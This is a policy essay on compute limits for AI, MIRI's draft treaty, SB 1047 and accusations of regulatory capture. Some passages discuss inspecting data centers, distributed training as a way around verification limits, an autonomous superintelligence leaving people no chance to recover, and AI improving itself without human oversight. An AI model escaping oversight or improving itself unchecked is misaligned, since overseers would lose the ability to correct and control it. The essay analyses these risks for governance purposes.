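One finding weakens the argument that more efficient training will let small actors catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of large models, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Many improvements mainly help developers who already have a lot of computing power. But one data-center chip can finish a run of 10^16 FLOP in about ten seconds, so the result doesn't show how fast a well-funded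 small firm would catch up. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested runs a thousand times larger, though still small. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, just below the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

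Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But lower loss can come from bigger training runs as well as from better methods, so the sevenfold figure doesn't belong in the table. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining. If so, the jump is largely a single event and is weak evidence of how fast progress will be next year.

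These rates can be used to estimate how long a limit could leave small actors alone. The largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023. Suppose training a dangerous model took all of that capacity for several months. If algorithms improved threefold a year, 16 H100s could do it in the same time after about ten and a half years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and if that money also bought 49 percent more performance each year, it would be enough after seven and a half years. Progress would probably be slower than this, since small clusters gain less from new methods, but Barnett's "few decades" still looks too long.

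A short pause hardly raises the problem of surveillance. At the same rates, the dangerous model would cost about half as much after six months and a twentieth as much after two years, so training it would still take a very large data center. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", which would begin just before dangerous AI arrived and last no longer than the leading countries' advantage over their rivals, but people may not know when to begin it. A serious objection to any short pause, though unrelated to surveillance, is that chips would keep improving, so developers might make a sudden leap when it ended.

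Scott Alexander largely accepted Barnett's premise for a permanent stop. He thought voters would abandon a ban once it applied to their laptops and gaming machines, and reported that most participants expected any pause to be temporary. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting tool, its predicted date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. He also remarked that California had all but banned building houses without becoming a police state. But a house is much easier to notice than a program on somebody's computer.

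### Inspecting buildings

Safety advocates reply that inspectors can monitor data centers without monitoring people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded, developed this reply into a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work, until researchers know how to make it safe.

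The supply of AI chips is unusually easy to monitor. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of their most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China has a growing supply chain of its own, so there will probably be more factories to monitor, but individuals can't build one themselves.

Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder, and the difficulty depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The best models will probably still be trained on clusters large enough to find, because the computation used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Regulators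 therefore wouldn't have to pursue small developers to enforce a rule that covers only the leading models of the day. They would have to if the rule were meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, because that ability gets cheaper to develop over time.

Inspectors already do comparable work in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the US government keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Data center inspectors might rerun parts of a declared job, as Shavit had proposed, or limit the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange much more data than running one did, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a new model.

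Most verification research leaves out personal computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, would exclude most ordinary processors and most graphics chips that manufacturers don't intend for data centers. It identifies the main threat to these exclusions as progress in distributed training, which spreads one training run across many places. If the technique became good enough, small clusters that each looked harmless could train a large model together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and inspect sites, also leaves out consumer hardware and doesn't settle whether people could use such hardware to break an agreement.

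So this research supports the advocates on limits that a government might adopt now, but it doesn't address Barnett's argument, which was about a future when consumer hardware is enough. *How to Catch a GPU* also covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that are the main worry of critics who object to surveillance.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would control

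Scher and colleagues would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times the proposed limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty would require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a rule that would affect many developers besides the big companies. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. That is around 2,800 chip-hours, or $8,400 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. A university group with that budget would have to hand over its training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector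 at the site. The licensing proposals of 2023 included no comparable requirements for small developers.

Governments would also have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because very few individuals own that much hardware and because a cluster that size would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. They accept that it could pass the approval threshold in a week without anyone noticing. The approval rule would therefore rely largely on honesty for the smallest runs.

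These caps work only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues agree with Barnett almost completely on this. They write that if the computation needed for training kept falling threefold a year, each year inspectors would have to watch clusters a third the size of the previous year's, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

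The paper's solution is for signatories to ban research on substantially better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training that could escape the limits, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. They would also ban funding, teaching and publishing such work. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialized uses would remain legal.

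They compare this with American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule.

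A research ban would not have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier example, algorithms improving threefold a year brought the largest data center's work within reach of 16 H100s after ten and a half years. If the ban slowed that improvement to 1.3-fold a year and nobody made better chips, this would take more than four decades. But progress comes in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold. A single secret discovery of that size would shorten the delay by seven and a half years. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a completely different kind of AI, and their treaty has no reliable way to find them.

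The treaty therefore avoids monitoring the public by monitoring scientists. Barnett had predicted that a lasting ban would require police to suppress what people normally consider free speech, and two years later supporters of a ban wrote those restrictions into a treaty. His prediction of a world government was less accurate. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions, although the body's director could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions or unspecified efforts to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their projects. Their people would live under rules made by two foreign governments, but only in this field, and either government could make the arrangement collapse by leaving.

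Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might put perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That argument should matter to anyone who shares Pope's fears, but it will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Everyone else would have to accept the certainty of inspectors and interviews for a doubtful benefit. Scher and colleagues also weaken their case by citing existing American surveillance, including surveillance of Americans, as a precedent.

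Part of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to control training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of much AI research, and they warned that stronger models would force inspectors to control what people did with existing AI as well. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". To prevent AI from building better AI without that oversight, inspectors might need to know which tasks a data center's models were performing, which is much closer to reading customers' requests than counting chips is.

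### The case against keeping AI scarce

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had opposed licensing in 2023. In *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, they objected to nonproliferation in general, meaning any policy that tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licensing, export controls and restrictions on open weights. They argued that as training becomes cheaper, such a policy can keep working only through increasingly draconian measures. Barnett had made the same argument about an indefinite ban, but Narayanan and Kapoor applied it to ordinary regulation as well.

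They also thought nonproliferation makes society brittle, because a government that relies on dangerous models being scarce has few other defenses when somebody steals one. They preferred resilience, which means strengthening defenses where an attacker would do damage. For example, software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defenses work against a stolen model, a foreign model or an illegally trained one.

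Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defenses against them. Even where defense eventually wins, there may be a period when attackers have better AI and nobody has yet secured hospitals and power grids. A superintelligence acting on its own might give people no chance to recover and improve their defenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against a policy that depends entirely on scarcity, but less so against a temporary limit, which could give defenders time to build resilience. Their case also depends on AI remaining a normal technology, with effects gradual enough for institutions to adapt. If they are wrong about that, whether a policy prevents the first disaster matters more than how brittle it is.

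### How much intrusion each measure needs

**Reporting** requires the least surveillance. A company that exceeds a compute threshold tells the government what it is training and how it tests the result, as Biden's 2023 executive order required. Officials can use subpoenas, whistleblowers and occasional audits to catch a company that lies. They don't need to know who owns every chip, and the rule is still useful if one report is missed.

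A voluntary limit could be even less intrusive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for deciding when AI companies should slow down. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so nobody would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build a much more capable model. The limit would also not apply to developers that refused to adopt it.

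**Licensing** adds tests, site visits and perhaps a register of large clusters. For the most capable models, this means inspecting a limited number of data centers, so Howard was wrong to say that it requires surveillance of all computers. The agency can tolerate some evasion, as tax authorities can. Licensing becomes more intrusive if officials try to keep requiring it for a dangerous ability after small firms can afford to build models that have it. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the computing threshold in law or making it expire, but it would then have to accept that such abilities will spread.

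A short international pause would require governments to check one another's large data centers and control chip exports for a year or two. Governments could do most of the checking with satellites, power records and site inspections. Small secret clusters would matter little because they could not catch up before the pause ended. The main risk to civil liberties is that governments would extend the pause, as Barnett feared.

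**An indefinite ban** is the only one of these measures for which the charge about enforcement is largely right. It would begin with a worldwide inventory of chips, limits on research and pressure on countries that refused to join. If the research limits failed, governments would have to choose between monitoring home computers and letting the ban lapse. Alexander expected them to let it lapse, and voters' attachment to their own computers makes that likely in a democracy. But Scher and colleagues believe nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and a government that shared this belief would find it very hard to leave home computers unmonitored.

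## Would the rules have protected large AI companies from competition?

Rules that send inspectors to only a few data centers leave ordinary computer users alone, but they may still benefit the companies that own those data centers. If every developer of advanced AI has to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers, the largest developers can most easily afford them. In 2023, critics began to say that large companies wanted regulation for this reason, and that sincere safety advocates were helping them get it. California's SB 1047 offered a partial test of this claim in 2024, when companies had to support or oppose a detailed bill and most of the largest opposed it.

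### Baptists and bootleggers

The critics borrowed a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws against selling alcohol. Baptists argued publicly for such laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the laws shut down their legal competitors. The two groups didn't have to plan anything together.

Marc Andreessen brought the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory into the argument about AI in June 2023. He cofounded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies by 2024. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) described AI's Baptists as people who honestly expect a catastrophe: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and shut out startups and open-source developers. Andreessen thought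 the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. In July 2023, according to Fortune, he said on a podcast that the big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel".

Andreessen wrote that companies use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". This makes the argument more serious than a denial of the danger. Even if AI is as dangerous as safety advocates fear, a legislature could turn their fear into a law that mainly helps OpenAI.

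Andreessen also wrote that some of the "Baptists," his term for sincere advocates of AI regulation, were really self-interested "bootleggers," because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them to attack AI. He called concern about AI risk a cult whose rich donors had until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He imagined that stopping AI's spread would require "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers."

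Calling paid researchers bootleggers changes what the word means. A bootlegger earns more because the law removes his competitors, but a safety researcher's salary doesn't depend on OpenAI's market share. If everyone paid to argue for a policy is a bootlegger, then a16z's lobbyists are too. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen himself gets richer the more AI succeeds.

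Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. Their growth is weak evidence that the law helped them, since some of it came from buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. The big banks also lobbied hard against much of Dodd-Frank. If it protected them anyway, as Andreessen believed, a company's opposition to a law doesn't prove that the law will hurt that company.

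Two well-known AI scientists made similar accusations in late October 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for regulatory capture. He told Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that he and other worried scientists were giving these executives ammunition, and that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Andrew Ng, who cofounded the research team Google Brain, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said some large companies didn't want to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In his letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he urged governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development.

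Andreessen accused companies of exploiting a fear that other people sincerely held, whereas Ng said the companies were creating it. Ng's version is harder to defend because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the dangers of superhuman AI long before OpenAI existed, and many of the people who repeated their warnings in 2023 had no AI product to sell. LeCun's version is closer to Andreessen's, but his employer, Meta, had a stake in the outcome. Meta published the weights of its models, and a strict licensing law might have stopped the company from doing so.

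### Altman's request for a license

The best evidence for these accusations was Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had the leading model, asked for an agency that could refuse licenses to OpenAI's rivals. Later that month, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed licenses for the most capable models.

Altman had also asked the senators to spare startups and open-source projects. This helps his case less than it seems to, because a small developer is no threat to OpenAI until it can train a model as good as OpenAI's best, and at that point it would need a license. A licensing rule can exempt most small companies and still slow the few that might overtake OpenAI.

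Altman may have asked for a license out of fear of the technology, to create a barrier against rivals, or to look responsible at a friendly hearing. Companies' private conduct is more informative. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted strict rules as a barrier would push for them hardest in private. Public support combined with private resistance looks more like an effort to protect a reputation.

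### What research on capture has found

Most people in the AI debate used "regulatory capture" as the economist George Stigler did in 1971, for cases in which established firms welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues define it more broadly, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, capture can include a weak law or a legislature's decision to pass nothing because companies persuaded it not to act.

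Researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation, and none of them then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of these the experts doubted it mattered. One said AI companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't turned the technology into a successful business. An economist said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out.

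These are the opinions of a small group, and the first of the two reasons is weaker now that the leading companies have large businesses to protect. Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A former congressional staffer described a subtler danger than a ban on newcomers, in which a large company asks the government to require the safety practices it already follows. This would cost the company nothing and force its competitors to catch up.

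The study also names Andreessen and LeCun among the corporate figures whose complaints about capture seem to serve their own interests. One interviewee said a16z announced in 2023 that it would donate to politicians who shared its views on technology, which many elected officials took as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. An open-source exemption can also be as valuable to a company as a license. In Europe, companies tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models. Cédric O, a former French official who cofounded the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

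AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* examines what the industry has said and done across many countries. It identifies 249 cases of industry influence in 100 articles and sorts them into 27 patterns. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the companies' most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. Because the cases come from articles, the count can't measure how often companies lobby for stricter rules unreported. But the cases, like the interviews, suggest that most of the visible pressure was against regulation.

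Other writers still expect safety rules to favor large companies, mainly because of how regulation works in general. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms have most of the resources. The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, applied Yandle's theory to AI safety and judged safety advocates less harshly than Andreessen did. It called many of them "undoubtedly sincere" and thought it unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. But it also saw why a leading company might want protection, since quality-adjusted prices for generative AI had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023 and the lead had kept passing among five or six firms.

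Large AI companies have a motive to seek rules that shut out competitors, and officials would depend on them for expertise, but neither fact shows that any particular rule would have that effect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. It also predicts that a regulator with power over AI would attract pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work the technology threatens. The R Street Institute would rely more on insurers and voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI. Several large technology companies founded the Partnership, which makes it an odd protection against their influence.

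### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at ordinary cloud prices. It also covered retrained versions of these models if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would revise the operation thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

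The dollar amounts matter to the accusation of regulatory capture because, as chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts more small developers, whereas a compute threshold alone would cover more of them. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a training run that costs $200 million today will cost about $90 million in two years, and a company that repeats it then will be exempt.

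Before training, the developer of a covered model had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, publish a version with trade secrets removed, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples were:

- a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
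- casualties or damage on the same scale from an AI system that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere didn't count. The developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

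The bill let developers decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough, without requiring a license. They would have up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the attorney general a signed statement. If the attorney general thought a developer had broken the law, he could sue, and a judge would decide. This was closer to the liability that Senator Hawley had suggested to Altman than to the agency Altman had asked for.

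Open-weight models raised the hardest question about competition. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall files from other people's computers. But developers had to explain in their safety plans how they tested for the effects of later changes, including the removal of safeguards. If a court decided that publishing a very capable model with removable safeguards was careless, no company could publish another one without legal risk. Startups that build on free models would then have to buy access from companies with closed models.

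The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to help researchers and startups get access to computing power. The cluster depended on money that the legislature had not yet approved.

### The August amendments

In early July, Wiener wrote to a16z that startups were safe from the bill because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. On August 2, the firm replied with a letter opposing the bill. It said that many startups had raised more than that from investors, and that the bill set no minimum cost for covering retrained models (a16z, 2024). The firm also argued that large companies could leave the paperwork to their "armies of lawyers", while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, "to the benefit of big tech".

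Two weeks later, Wiener accepted amendments that dealt with several of these complaints.

| | The bill a16z criticized | The bill the legislature passed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division with power to change the thresholds | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models that approves changes to the compute thresholds |
| Retrained models | No minimum cost | Exempt unless retraining cost more than $10 million |
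| Safety statements | Company officers sign under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs, with no perjury clause |
| Fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | Possible before any harm | Possible only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

The new board would have reserved one seat for an AI safety expert, one for the open-source community and one for the AI industry. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have ruled out anyone with shares in OpenAI or Google.

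Parts of a16z's case were weak even before the amendments. The letter argued that the bill would soon reach startups because at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that was the threshold for retraining a covered model, and the three models (Google's Gemini Ultra, Meta's largest Llama and probably GPT-4) had passed it during their original training. No model then available is known to have passed the main threshold of 10^26. The letter also compared the thresholds to export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. The comparison is a fair warning about thresholds based only on computing power, but SB 1047 also had a cost threshold.

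The firm's argument about uncertainty was stronger. There was no agreed way to audit an AI model for catastrophic risk, so a startup could not know what an auditor would demand or what a judge would consider reasonable. A large company can survive a wrong guess about either. The firm also objected in its letter that the bill favored closed models over open ones, and the amendments did not fully address this.

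### The attacks on the bill's sponsors

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and SB 1047 had three sponsors, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Opponents focused on the center, which they described as an arm of effective altruism because Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars. They also attacked its director, Dan Hendrycks, for holding shares in Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems for flaws. A law requiring audits might have brought Gray Swan customers, so this was a rare case in which "bootlegger" fit its original meaning of someone who stands to profit from a regulation. Hendrycks gave up the shares, worth about $20 million, after the criticism began. He also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety.

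The Center's grants show who wanted the bill, but a charity doesn't gain a share of the AI market by paying for advocacy. The other two sponsors also don't fit well with the idea of a single movement. Encode Justice was a youth group founded by teenagers, and Economic Security California Action, which contributed the idea of CalCompute, was a progressive organization interested mainly in sharing the benefits of AI.

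a16z later described advocacy groups like these as a mix of idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. SB 1047's sponsors also accused their opponents of self-interest. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, quotes Teri Olle of the last group blaming the bill's defeat on a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to stay unregulated. Wiener described the bill as oversight of "massive corporations".

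### Which companies supported it?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk praised it, and xAI supported it. Anthropic objected to an early version and asked for changes. Wiener made several of them in August, and Anthropic then said the bill was good on balance. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also backed it, according to the sponsors, some against their employers' position.

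| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Main way of releasing models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Closed |
| Google | Opposed | Closed, with smaller open-weight models |
| Meta | Opposed | Open-weight |
| Anthropic | Supported after amendments | Closed |
| xAI | Supported | Mostly closed |

OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was about a year old and was preparing Grok-3, which would pass the bill's compute threshold. If established companies had devised the bill to hold back their challengers, these positions should have been reversed. Even a16z, in the same letter that warned the bill would benefit big tech, wrote that it had drawn resistance from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem".

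Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is the weakest evidence about capture, because the bill's treatment of open weights gave Meta a reason to fear it that OpenAI and Google didn't share to the same degree. OpenAI's opposition is stronger evidence. The company said that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that a state law would drive developers out of California. OpenAI may only have wanted a regulator it could influence more easily, and nothing in the fight over the bill disproves this. Altman had asked for a federal license, while the bill would have brought lawsuits and audits. A company can want the first and fear the second, especially if it is rich enough to be worth suing. But if support for a rule and opposition to it both count as signs of a plot, companies' positions can't be used to test whether there was one.

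Anthropic's position is awkward for the bill's defenders because the company had already published a policy for testing its models and increasing its precautions as they became more capable, and SB 1047 would have made something similar compulsory for everyone. That resembles the strategy the former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues. In 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The advantage to Anthropic from SB 1047 would probably have been small, since OpenAI and Google had adopted comparable policies by the summer of 2024. Anthropic also did not need the bill to be strict, since the changes it asked for weakened an early version.

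The companies' positions are good evidence of what they expected and wanted, but poor evidence of what would have happened ten years later. Suppose audits, tests and legal advice cost every covered developer $5 million a year. That is 5 percent of a $100 million training run and 0.5 percent of a $1 billion run, so the smallest covered developer would carry ten times the relative burden of the largest. This would be a real advantage for big companies, though a startup that can raise $100 million can usually raise another $5 million. Fines under the bill rose with the cost of training, which reduced the advantage a little. Damages were not tied to training costs, so a single large judgment that Google would survive could have bankrupted a startup.

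A change in the law's scope could have mattered more than these costs. Once the bill passed, large companies that had opposed it would have hired compliance staff, sent experts to hearings and suggested standards for the audits. After some years they might have defended the law against repeal, as firms often do with rules they have paid to follow. The fixed dollar thresholds would have limited the damage to competition, but a later legislature could have lowered them. The law could have affected open-weight developers much sooner, through the first court decision against one that had published a dangerous model.

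### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a smaller one in a hospital or a power station might face none. He did not mention regulatory capture, effective altruism or the danger of a cartel. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe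 before acting, and said a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing, but he wanted it to rest on better evidence.

Newsom's first objection is nearly the opposite of a16z's. The firm feared that the bill would reach startups, and Wiener had added cost limits to reassure people who shared that fear. A law that met Newsom's objection would have covered smaller models, and so more of the developers least able to afford auditors and lawyers. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised neither criticism while there was still time to change it.

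On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading AI experts would help the state develop its policy (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. a16z had invested in her startup. Supporters of SB 1047 saw this as proof of who had won. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, they would have to show that industry pressure caused the veto and that the veto harmed the public. Newsom gave other reasons in his letter, though a governor who had yielded to investors would be unlikely to say so.

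## How did the accusation fare once its supporters had influence in the White House?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z and opponents of AI rules, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They did so partly because of what they said Biden's officials had told them about AI in private. Trump won, repealed Biden's executive order on AI and appointed an AI adviser who shared their suspicion of safety rules. Eighteen months after he took office, his administration was deciding when companies could release their best models.

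### The disputed meetings of May 2024

Fortune reported that the founders gave three main reasons on their own podcast for backing Trump: taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains the "final straw". He said Biden's 2023 order on AI would create "basically an OPEC of AI", and asked whether the officials were ignorant or were deliberately setting up a cartel. He also said the founders had warned in a private conversation that regulating the technology, instead of its uses, could lead to a ban on some kinds of math. The reply, which he said he was quoting verbatim, was that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that officials would do the same to any area of math they thought was "leading in a bad direction".

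In late November, three weeks after the election, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had laid out a plan for full government control. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reports him saying they told him not to bother starting AI companies, because there would be "two or three companies and we're just gonna control them". He gave the journalist Bari Weiss a similar account in December. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), which dates the meetings to May, quotes him saying that officials told his firm "flat out" not to fund AI startups.

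In all three interviews, Andreessen said that Biden's policy would leave AI to a few large companies. But in July, as Fortune reported it, he was inferring the cartel from a public order and wasn't sure that officials intended it. By November he said that they had announced it to him. If they had told him in May that they would permit only two or three companies, it is odd that he still wondered in July whether they understood what they were doing. He may have been holding something back before the election, or Fortune's short report may have left out relevant parts of the 90-minute podcast. His account may also have become more definite as he repeated it, as often happens with retold stories.

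Horowitz later gave a milder version of the exchange about mathematics. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalled telling an official that AI is math, so restricting models would mean outlawing some of it. "Yes, we can do that," the official answered, adding that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still classified. Horowitz was understandably shocked, but he had raised the idea of outlawing math himself. In his telling, the official claimed only that the government had the power to do it, while in Andreessen's version the official threatened to use that power.

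Neither founder named the officials in these accounts, and TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew how the others in the room would remember what happened. *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024), a post on the conservative blog Power Line, found it "not at all clear" who in the administration, if anyone, had presented such a plan, although its writer admired Andreessen and had watched the Rogan interview. The Washington Examiner's columnist thought the story credible, mainly because she already believed that Democrats wanted to control everything.

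Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three, disputed the story when Weiss asked him about it and denied having heard anything like it, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. In the same interview, he said he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. His denial is weak evidence on its own, since he had not attended Andreessen's meetings and would have had reason to keep quiet about a plan that favored him. It still has some weight, because officials could hardly have run a cartel without telling the companies in it.

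Biden's public policy doesn't fit a settled plan of this kind either. His order left developers free to release what they liked. In July 2024 his Commerce Department published the study of open-weight models that the order had called for, and advised against restricting them for the time being. Most likely, one or more officials said they expected AI to end up with a few closely supervised companies, and perhaps told investors not to waste their money. Saying this to a venture capitalist would be revealing, but it wouldn't amount to a decision to ban startups.

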